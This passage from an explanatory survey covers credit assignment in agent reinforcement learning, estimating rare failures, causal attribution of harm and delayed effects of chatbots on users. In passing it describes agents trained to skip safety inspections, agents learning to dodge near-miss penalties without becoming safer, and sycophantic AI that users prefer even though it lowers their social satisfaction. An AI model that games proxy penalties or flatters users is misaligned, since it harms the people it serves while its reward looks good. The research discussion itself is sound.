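RUDDER also rewards each step for the change in a forecast, but it has to learn the forecast from past returns. TRACE needs no such training because the frozen model can already recognise relevant evidence. It can also reward a useful search in an attempt that later goes wrong. A search may return only a list of links, and the evidence then appears when the agent opens one, so Tao and colleagues spread the credit over three consecutive tool calls. They then add this credit, with a small weight, to the GRPO advantage.

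The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions that an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series:

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | GiGPO | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 7.2 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| 30 billion | 8.4 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 42.6 |

GRPO, which uses only the final score, accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement over the untrained models, even with up to 60 tool calls per attempt. Finer credit assignment added about 6 points. GiGPO did worse than GRPO here, perhaps because agents that write their own search queries seldom reach the same situation twice. Each comparison rests on a single training run, but TRACE also beat GRPO on three other benchmarks with both models.

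The smaller model's accuracy fell to 31.1% when Tao and colleagues gave the additional credit too much weight, and to 28.9%, below GRPO's accuracy, when they spread credit over too many tool calls. The frozen model's score measures how predictable the answer has become, which is only a proxy for a correct result. A document that mentions the right name could raise the score without supporting the answer.

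The method also needs a short answer that someone knows in advance. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would work as well for a software change across many files, which could have many correct solutions. It is harder still to apply to a delayed harm, because nobody knows during training which harm will follow.

### Credit for a lucky attempt

A drawback of more detailed credit is that it divides the same few attempts into smaller samples. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation in ALFWorld that eight attempts reached. The agent chose action A in seven attempts and succeeded in six of those seven. It chose action B once and succeeded.

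Ignoring discounting, the mean score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. Action A's average credit is about −0.05, and B's is +0.38. GiGPO therefore pushes the policy towards B because of a single attempt. If all success rates were equally likely before these attempts, the best estimates afterwards would be 78% for A and 67% for B.

Li and colleagues define a divergent anchor as a situation in which the agent tried at least one action repeatedly but may have tried others only once. Such situations become more common as training goes on, because an improving agent settles on one action in most situations and tries others only occasionally. Their share rose from 9% to 28% during training, and GiGPO's rewards began to swing up and down in the later stages.

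Their method, ECPO, makes two corrections. It first moves each action's average return towards the average for the situation:

(n × action's average + κ × situation's average) / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of times the agent tried the action, and κ sets the strength of the correction. The correction moves the average for an action tried once much further than the average for one tried seven times. ECPO then multiplies the step's credit by a weight that depends on how much of the variation in returns the choice of action explains. In this example, the choice between A and B explains only about 2% of that variation, since most of it is between attempts that all chose A. B's step credit falls from 0.38 to less than 0.03. The weight causes nearly all of this drop, because ECPO rescales the corrected averages before using them, which largely undoes the first correction.

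With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, ECPO's success rate was 5.2 points higher than GiGPO's on ALFWorld and 7.3 points higher on WebShop. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 points. The warning seems sound whatever the size of these gains, because it follows from the arithmetic of small samples. A group of eight machines with one failure has the same problem, because whichever action happened to come before that failure would get the blame.

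*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, which varies the balance between the two kinds of credit from step to step. It measures how surprising each response was, using the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens, and divides this by the average for the attempt to get c. The advantage is

A = (1 − λ) × A(attempt) + λ × A(step), with λ = 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1

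The step-level comparison supplies three-quarters of the credit for a response of average surprise, and all of the credit for one at least twice as surprising as average. The reasoning is that a model tends to be less certain when it has several real options, and the choice between them may then matter more.

On ALFWorld, GACA reached a 96.9% success rate with the smaller model. The same training reached 85.9% with only whole-attempt credit, 84.6% with only step credit, and 93.1% with the best fixed mixture of the two. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each attempt lowered GACA's result to 88.5%, so it matters which steps get more step-level credit. GACA's advantage over the fixed mixture is less certain, because it amounts to about five of the 128 test tasks and comes from one training run in which the experimenters picked the checkpoint that did best on those tasks.

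GACA and ECPO partly conflict in how they weight step-level credit. Rare actions are often surprising, so GACA tends to give step-level credit the most weight where it may be based on a single attempt. ECPO would give it the least weight there. Both methods improved on GiGPO's published results, but comparing them directly would require the same training setup for both.

The published success rates, in per cent, for the 7-billion-parameter model are:

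| Method | Source of the additional step credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | Other actions in the same situation | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | The model's judgement, given the outcome | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| ECPO | As GiGPO, with less weight on weak evidence | 91.9 | 74.7 |
| GACA | As GiGPO, with more weight on surprising steps | 98.2 | 83.6 |

The differences between GiGPO, HCAPO and ECPO are small enough to be chance. GACA's lead is larger, but part of it probably comes from the training setup. For the smaller model, GACA's control scored 85.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for GRPO in Feng and colleagues' experiments, even though both methods rely on the score of the whole attempt. Step-level credit clearly helps on these tasks, but the table isn't enough to tell which version is best.

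### How short the test tasks are

ALFWorld ends an attempt after at most 50 steps, and WebShop usually limits attempts to 15. Tao and colleagues trained search agents on longer tasks, but with a four-minute timeout for each attempt. A failure that takes 200 days to appear takes 72,000 times as long as that timeout.

None of these methods shortens the wait, because they all use the final score in training. TRACE can measure progress earlier, but only because someone already knows the answer. Ord quotes Steve Newman on training models to manage month-long projects: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to ..." With the other methods, a group of eight attempts at such a project would provide at most eight bits after a month, and step-level credit could only divide that information among the steps.

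Comparing attempts also requires the agent to restart the same task from the same point. That is easy with a simulated kitchen or a copy of a code repository. But an agent that advises a company for a year can't go back to January and try seven other strategies with the same customers and competitors, and eight different companies would differ in many ways besides the advice they got.

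## What can be learned about harms that almost never happen?

Every method described so far needs some failures to learn from. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If each trial fails independently with a small probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials drops to 5% when pn reaches about 3. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below ε therefore takes about 3/ε trials without a failure. A lower confidence level requires fewer trials, but the number still scales as 1/ε.

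After 1,000 skipped inspections without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. In this example that is also the true rate, so if 100 agents each skip 1,000 inspections, about five of them will see no failures. Every skip will have gained those agents 1 unit, so training will make them skip more.

The number of trials needed to show that an action is worth its risk grows with the size of the possible harm. If an action gains b units and a failure loses L, the action is worth taking only if it raises the failure rate by less than b/L, and ruling out a higher rate takes about 3L/b trials without a failure. For a gain of one unit, that is 3,000 trials if a failure loses 1,000 units and 3 million if it loses a million. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that thinks one accident by its self-driving car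 would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving, and so would have to test the car for at least 100 million miles.

Measuring a rate precisely takes longer still. According to Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, the number of trials needed to estimate a failure rate μ with a relative error of e is about

(1 − μ) / (μe²)

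Estimating a failure rate with an error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, however long they take to appear. That means about 33,000 trials for the skipped inspections and 100 billion for a failure rate of one in a billion.

### Testing where failures are likely

A tester who can choose the conditions of each test can run more tests where failures are likely and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let p(x) be how often condition x occurs in normal use, and q(x) how often the tester tries it. Each failure under condition x then counts with a weight of

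w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights over all failures, divided by the number of tests.

Suppose that after a skipped inspection, only machines with a cracked casing fail. These make up 1% of machines, and 30% of them fail, so the overall failure rate is 0.3%. A tester runs 1,000 tests, half on cracked machines and half on sound ones, and about 150 cracked machines fail. Because cracked machines are 1% of all machines but 50% of those tested, each failure is weighted by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which gives an estimated rate of 150 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.3%. The typical error is about 7.5% of the estimate. If the tester chose machines at random, matching that precision would take about 59,000 tests.

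The tester had to know that cracks matter, and this is the main difficulty with the method. If condition x leads to failure with probability f(x), the estimate varies least when

q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x)

The best choice of tests thus depends on the failure probabilities the tests are meant to estimate. If the condition fully determines the outcome, the ideal q selects only conditions that cause failure, and every weight equals the overall failure rate. A single test would then give that rate exactly, but the tester would need to know the rate already to set up the test.

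A poor choice of q usually makes a system look too safe. Suppose sound machines also fail, at a rate of 0.1%, which raises the overall rate to 0.4%. There is a 61% chance that the 500 tests on sound machines show no failure, which leaves the estimate near 0.3%. If one fails, it counts as 1.98 failures and the estimate jumps by 0.2 percentage points. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a tester normally runs only one. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with bounds that hold for a limited number of simulations.

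Long horizons make the weights harder to control. If the tester intervenes at every step, a run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps, so small changes compound as they do when a policy changes. A few runs with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to estimate f. They tested it on two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around a random track and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that had to stay standing from a random starting pose. The typical humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes, after training on fewer than 300,000. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the training took, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

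The finished agent fell too rarely to give the network enough examples. But it had fallen far more often earlier in training, and those episodes were already recorded. The network trained on them and learned to predict failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. It is in effect a value function for an opponent who receives a reward of 1 whenever the agent fails.

To search for failures, the researchers drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table shows the median results for five agents of each kind:

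| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method was to rerun the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This took about 10,000 episodes for the typical humanoid, but it found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those conditions.

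The predictor helped less with estimating how often the agents failed, because an estimate has to cover all the ways in which an agent fails, while a search can stop at the first failure. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the driving agent (14 times fewer), and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (34 times fewer).

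Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of them had never fallen, so the tests gave no basis for choosing among them. The version chosen with the predictor's help was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

All this assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is g(x) × h, where g(x) is the difficulty of starting condition x and h is the agent's general tendency to fail. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it provides 1,000 times as many examples of failure from which to learn g. The network's estimate of h can be wrong without changing which conditions look most dangerous, because the error multiplies every prediction by the same number.

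The assumption is plausible for a humanoid that falls from awkward poses throughout its training, but much less so for harms that require an ability the weaker agents lack. A coding agent that can't find a password in a company's files can't misuse one, so its records contain no examples of misuse. The predictor would direct most tests to situations in which weak agents made ordinary errors. If it rated the dangerous situations at a ten-thousandth of the usual risk, the square-root rule would cut their share of the tests about a hundredfold relative to the others. The tester would probably find nothing and report a low risk.

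Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the new failures look nothing like the old ones. They suggest running random tests alongside it, so that the combination takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone. For a truly new kind of harm, though, the tester still needs about 3/ε trials.

### Newer methods in driving, robotics and language models

The tester in those experiments could choose only the starting conditions. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary that changes the environment at every step, for example by controlling the surrounding cars. In a small grid world with a failure rate of about 0.4%, their estimate settled after 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for random testing.

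Such methods now work on commercial systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two of them to a self-driving truck system, and both found failures where random testing found none. The slower method found failures that were more varied and more likely to occur in practice, which is useful because a search can otherwise keep returning the same unlikely accident.

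As a robot improves, random scenarios produce fewer failures to learn from. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a failure predictor to train robots as well as test them. The predictor learns from the current policy's successes and failures, ranks new scenarios by risk, and directs the collection of training data towards the risky ones. A specialist policy trains on this data and, in most of the tasks, takes over from the original policy when the predicted risk is high. The combined system failed 59–67% less often than the original policy in walking and object-handling tasks, and 8–25% less often on benchmarks for models that turn images and instructions into actions.

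He and colleagues keep the original policy because training on dangerous cases can weaken performance on ordinary ones. They illustrate this with a small classification task that has ten exceptional regions and many ordinary ones. They trained one network on all ten exceptional regions but only one ordinary region, and another on one exceptional region and ten ordinary ones. In the nine exceptional regions that only the first network had seen, the first network was right 77% of the time and the second was right 45% of the time. On ordinary cases, the first scored 71% and the second 92%.

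Language models allow a more direct approach. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often a model gives a particular rare kind of output to a fixed prompt. They change the parameters of a copy of the model until it produces that output much more often. Then they sample from the copy and weight each sample by

probability under the original model / probability under the copy

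Both numbers are easy to compute because a language model gives a probability for every token it writes. The method needs no examples of the rare output. It adjusts the copy using a score that rises as the copy gets closer to producing that output, and a penalty that limits how far the copy drifts from the original.

Yang and colleagues tested this on over 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In their most easily checked setting, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, even counting the computation needed to alter the copy. With the smaller model, 128 samples then gave estimates that were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth in 95% of repeated runs. That is imprecise, but 128 random samples would almost certainly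 contain no such event. An earlier method they cite achieved gains of 10 to 20 times for harmful outputs with probabilities of around one in 10,000, and needed examples of those outputs.

This removes the dependence on weaker agents, but someone has to specify the harm precisely enough for a program to recognise it. In the most easily checked setting, the events were particular tokens appearing in the text, because the researchers could calculate their true probabilities independently. A program can't check in the same way whether financial advice will ruin a customer two years later.

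### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Some systems now run so often that people can count their rare harms directly. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares its record with what would be expected of human drivers over the same distance, using the human-driver rates Waymo publishes. For deaths, the expected figure instead uses the 2025 national rate, which NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles.

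| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Deaths | about 3 | at least 1 |

Waymo therefore had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles.

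The evidence on deaths is much weaker. A fleet with the national death rate would drive 271 million miles without a death about 5% of the time. Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance at which a record of no deaths would show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the national average. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, calculated this distance as 275 million miles using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

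*Data*, from the news site Tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. If that were the only death, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the national rate. The fleet would have to reach about 431 million miles without another death to bring the bound below 1.10. The calculation includes deaths regardless of fault, as Waymo's injury figures do. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths.

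More recent national figures still put the expected number of deaths at about three. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, and NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the first six months. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's figures cover city streets.

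Detecting a modest improvement would take far longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that demonstrating a 20% reduction in deaths would take 5 billion miles. That is about 18 times Waymo's total. The paper criticises such estimates for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

All these bounds also assume a constant failure rate. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, and that many of the miles may therefore have come from a different system. If each version drove only a tenth of the total, zero deaths in one version's miles would rule out only death rates above 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the national average. Waymo combines data from its versions because smaller samples provide less information.

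### Near misses and harms that can happen only once

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways although nobody had been hurt. Three cars had entered an active construction closure, and in a separate incident a car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo's low injury rate was little evidence about this danger, because the company had driven few freeway miles and left those miles out of its comparison.

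Near misses are useful because they are more common than the accidents they resemble:

P(accident) = P(near miss) × P(accident after a near miss)

Counting near misses shows how often they happen, but the chance that such an event causes harm is harder to measure. If cars enter a construction closure three times without a collision, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the collision risk is no higher than 63% per entry. Any judgement that such entries are dangerous has to rely on what people already know about cars and road workers.

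If the second factor is known, near misses can serve as a surrogate, like the wear reading in the inspection example. An agent can then train on penalties for near misses. He et al. build on a driving system that trains on both near misses and avoidable crashes. As with other surrogates, the agent may learn to avoid the penalty without becoming safer.

Testers who have a simulator can go further with multilevel splitting, which divides the route to an accident into stages and starts new runs from those that got furthest. A one-in-a-million accident might consist of six stages that each have a 10% chance of leading to the next, and testers can estimate each chance with a few hundred runs. The method requires a score for how close a run came to the accident. Yang and colleagues note that many harms by language-model agents, such as deleting important data, have no obvious score of this kind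 because they either happen or don't.

A cruder approach is to test each safeguard separately. If three safeguards each fail independently 1% of the time, all three fail together once in a million cases. But if a power cut disables all three once in 1,000 cases, the real rate is about 1,000 times higher. Testing them one at a time would not reveal this shared cause of failure.

Related cases can also provide evidence about a harm before it occurs. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in their place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. This method covers only the crashes that humans have, so it won't include one in which a software fault makes a car treat a lane closed for construction as open.

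A harm that can happen only once has no failure rate to measure. If the first failure would shut an agent down for good, every agent still running has no failures on its record, whatever its risk. Any estimate then has to come from near misses and related cases, and it depends heavily on whether those cases are in fact related.

Suppose similar past decisions suggest a risk of 0.01%. There is a 5% chance that the new decision differs in some way that makes them irrelevant, and in that case the risk is 10%. The total risk is

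0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.51%

This is about fifty times the estimate from the past cases. A million more clean trials of the old kind could lower it by at most 0.01 points. Reducing the rest requires evidence about how the new decision differs from the old ones.

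## What if a harm shows only by comparison with what did not happen?

When a machine fails after a skipped inspection, the agent learns that the machine broke but not whether an inspection would have saved it. Statisticians describe this gap with potential outcomes. Every machine has an outcome that would follow a skip, Y(skip), and one that would follow an inspection, Y(inspect), where 1 is a failure and 0 is no failure. The effect of skipping on that machine is

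Y(skip) − Y(inspect)

The agent only ever observes one of the two outcomes.

This hides the benefit of inspecting as well as the harm of skipping. If the agent inspects 1,000 machines, it prevents two failures on average (assuming inspections never cause any), but the two machines it saved look just like the 997 that were never in danger.

A randomised trial solves part of this problem. If the machines the agent inspects are chosen by coin flip, the inspected and skipped groups contain the same mix of machines on average, so the difference in their failure rates (0.2 percentage points) is the average effect of skipping an inspection. Like hindsight credit, this average doesn't show which failures the agent caused.

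### Did skipping cause this particular failure?

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity, or PN. This is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without an action, given that both did occur. If p₁ is the failure rate after a skip, p₀ is the lower rate after an inspection, and chance decides which machines the agent skips, they prove that

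(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

With rates of 0.3% and 0.1%, the lower limit is two thirds and the upper limit is 1. More data would not narrow this range, because two different worlds fit the same failure rates:

| Machines per 1,000 that would | If inspections are harmless | If inspections can cause failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fail either way | 1 | 0 |
| Fail only after a skip | 2 | 3 |
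| Fail only after an inspection | 0 | 1 |
| Survive either way | 997 | 996 |

In the right-hand column, a technician occasionally leaves a bolt loose. Both columns show three failures per 1,000 skipped inspections and one per 1,000 completed inspections, but skipping caused two of the three failures in the left-hand column and all three in the right-hand column.

If we assume that inspections are never harmful, only the left-hand column remains and PN is exactly two thirds. The general formula under this assumption is PN = 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, p₁/p₀. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible. In a randomised comparison, a relative risk above 2 guarantees that the action was more likely than not the cause. But a lower relative risk doesn't show that the action probably wasn't the cause. At 1.5, for example,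 PN could be anywhere from one third to 1, so a court that dismissed every such case might dismiss some in which the action was probably to blame.

Knowing how an action causes harm can also narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does this with incomplete maps of which variables affect which. In the earlier example, suppose skipping raises the chance of a high wear reading from 5% to 20% and affects failure only through wear. At most 25% of machines can then have a high reading under at least one of the two choices, so at least 75% would have a normal reading under both. These machines fail at a rate of 0.033% whatever the agent does, and they account for at least a twelfth of the failures after a skip. The upper limit falls from 1 to 11/12, provided that nothing else affects both wear and failure. If the machine that failed had a normal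 reading, the limit falls to about 6%.

Tian and Pearl also show that an experiment can reveal more when combined with records of what people choose for themselves. In their hypothetical lawsuit, a man has died after taking a drug. In the experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. Based on these rates alone, and assuming the drug never prevents a death, the chance that it killed him is 12.5%.

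Outside the experiment, half the patients chose the drug. Two of 1,000 users died, as did 28 of 1,000 non-users. In the experiment, the death rate without the drug was 14 per 1,000, which implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so the two users who died must have died because of the drug. Tian and Pearl invented the numbers, and a small change would weaken the conclusion. If the death rate without the drug were 14.5 per 1,000, the lower limit on PN would fall from 100% to 50%.

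### Records that cover only some decisions

Sometimes one of the two decisions leaves no outcome to record. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, study court records from Pennsylvania. If a judge grants bail, the court learns whether the defendant returns for the hearing. If the judge denies it, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a program trained on such records estimates

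P(outcome | case, the human's decision)

when the question was P(outcome | case).

Suppose 1,000 defendants look the same on paper, and judges release the 500 who seem reliable in person. Fifty of them (10%) miss their hearing. If 40% of the other 500 would have missed theirs, releasing all 1,000 would lead to 250 missed hearings (25%). A program that relied on the recorded 10% rate to recommend releasing everyone with this profile would predict only 100.

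Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of handling the missing outcomes in three kinds of model. They warn that a program trained on past decisions can influence future ones, which then become training data.

Comparing judges can recover some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work on bail that used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, some more lenient than others. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants and six miss their hearing, while a lenient judge releases 90 and 15 miss theirs. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the additional 30 defendants account for nine missed hearings, a rate of 30%. The comparison provides no outcomes for the ten defendants both judges would detain.

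An AI assistant that refuses suspicious requests creates a similar gap. Its developers may find out what people did with the answers it gave, but not what they would have done with the ones it withheld. Answering a random sample of the refused requests would fill the gap, but would also cause some of the harm that the refusals prevent.

### Going back to try the other action

Software agents have an advantage over courts, because developers can sometimes save the situation before a decision and return to it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* defines the credit for an action a, compared with a reference action a′, as

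Δ = E[R(a) − R(a′) | the same state before the action]

where R is the final reward. The survey proves that the average difference between paired runs is an unbiased estimate of Δ if the tester restores the same state before each run and then treats both runs alike. They must continue with the same policy for the same length of time, face the same kind of chance events and go through the same final check. For example, a developer could save a coding agent's whole environment just before an edit, run the task 50 times with the edit and 50 times with an alternative, and compare the success rates.

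The size of the harm depends on the reference it is measured against. If skipping an inspection is 1 unit worse than inspecting, it is only half a unit worse than the usual policy of an agent that skips half the time. According to the survey, every claim about credit should therefore include its reference.

Saving the conversation is not enough to restore the state. When a developer feeds the same text back into a language model, the model's internal state may differ slightly from the original, and files or databases that the agent changed stay changed. The survey recommends repeating the same action from what is supposedly the same starting point to see how much the results vary. A difference between the results of two actions means little if it is no larger than this variation.

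Without restoration, a text record may not show even whether an action helped or did harm. The survey proves this with a hidden variable. To put its construction in terms of the inspections, suppose half of all machines have an old casing and half have a new one. The agent inspects every old machine and skips every new one, but its log doesn't mention the casing. Every machine keeps working, so the log contains equal numbers of inspections and skips, all followed by success. Two different worlds would produce this log:

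| Casing | Action taken | Result | Other action, world A | Other action, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Inspect | Works | Would fail | Would work |
| New | Skip | Works | Would work | Would fail |

In world A, inspections save the old machines and make no difference to the new ones, so inspecting a machine raises its chance of working by one half on average. In world B, the old machines didn't need an inspection, and opening a new machine's casing would have broken it, so inspecting a machine lowers its chance of working by one half on average. Even with a billion log entries, we could not tell the two worlds apart.

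Adding the casing to the log would not be enough, because the agent never skipped an old machine or inspected a new one. To estimate an effect from past records, researchers need a log of everything that influenced both the choice and the result, from an agent that tried each action in each kind of situation. An agent that occasionally chose at random would soon discover which world it was in. Many logs are more informative than the one in this example, but an agent's transcript can easily leave out something that matters, such as a program still running in the background.

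The survey treats a language model's judgement of which step mattered as only a prediction unless someone has checked it against real reruns. By that standard, much of the step-level credit for language-model agents is not evidence of cause, even where it improves training.

A randomised trial measures an average effect over many cases, and a restored environment measures the average effect in one situation. Neither normally shows what caused a single failure, because chance events after the decision can differ between runs. To find the cause, testers have to replay the same chance events or add an assumption, such as that inspections never cause failures.

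### Harms that build up over weeks of use

Nobody can restore a person to an earlier state to see what would have happened without a chatbot. If someone talks to a chatbot every evening for a month and grows lonelier, the chatbot may be the cause, or they may have started talking to it because they were already losing touch with friends. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 people and found that continued use of AI for companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people, but it has the same difficulty because it did not assign participants to use a chatbot or go without.

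In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that developers train models on what users like in the moment and miss slower effects on users' skills, relationships and independence. They point out that long-term changes are hard to attribute to a model because so much else happens in users' lives, and that the evidence usually arrives too late to influence the model's training. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call this a credit assignment problem in which training relies on whatever is quick to measure, such as engagement. They want AI companies to offer an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. Neither paper presents new experimental evidence for these harms.

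The clearest evidence comes from randomised trials. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that assigned 1,364 American adults to four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal problems with an AI that, depending on the group, agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The fourth group had none. People with the agreeable AI felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful, but they were less satisfied with their real-life social contacts than people with the neutral AI (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

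In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Training on this preference would therefore favour the style with the worse delayed effect. The harm was modest, though. Participants with the agreeable AI spent as much time with other people as those with the neutral one, and their emotional well-being was no different. Satisfaction with social contacts was also an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome of the trial.

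A difference of 0.19 points is too small for any user to notice, and amounts to about a fifth of a standard deviation. Under the earlier conventions, detecting it takes

n = 2 × 2.8² / 0.2² ≈ 390

people per group. Ibrahim and colleagues note that small effects like this could still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

### Choosing the comparison

Comparing users only before and after a change can be misleading. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a personal questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. People's feelings of closeness to the AI rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from first to last, and the rise was about the same in all three groups. A company that had given everyone the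 memory feature would have seen this rise and might well have credited the feature.

Participants in two of the groups also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Every group talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether this would have happened without one.

Whether something counts as harm can depend on the comparison group. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. But compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, a month earlier, the emotional group was no worse off and the politics group was better off. By that standard, the emotional conversations did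 no damage but took up time that could have done more good. This second comparison is weaker evidence because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many.

The same trial varied how strongly the AI tried to form a relationship with the user. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more came to want the AI more while liking it less. The published figures imply that roughly 25% of people showed this pattern with the relationship-seeking versions and 21% with the relationship-avoiding ones. Tian and Pearl's formula gives a range of about 17% to 100% for the chance that the AI's behaviour caused the pattern in a particular user who showed it. The trial is good evidence that the behaviour affects some people, but it doesn't show which ones.

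### Growing reliance and lost skills

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether help from an AI makes people worse at working alone. Participants worked on 12 fraction problems with or without an AI, then three more without it. Those who started with the AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for those who never had it.

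Part of this gap may have come from missing data, much as in the bail records. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but it is hard to score that low when an AI supplies the answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so the control group probably lost more of its weakest members. In a second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before anyone received help, and the exclusion rates were nearly equal. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% compared with 77%) but remained statistically significant.

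In the second experiment, people who said they mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so existing differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the evidence on longer periods is mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial in which access to an assistant raised scores on later tests, taken without it, by 0.27 standard deviations. In another trial it covers, students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than a control group on a surprise test 45 days later. According to the review, results tend to depend on how much of the thinking people still do themselves.

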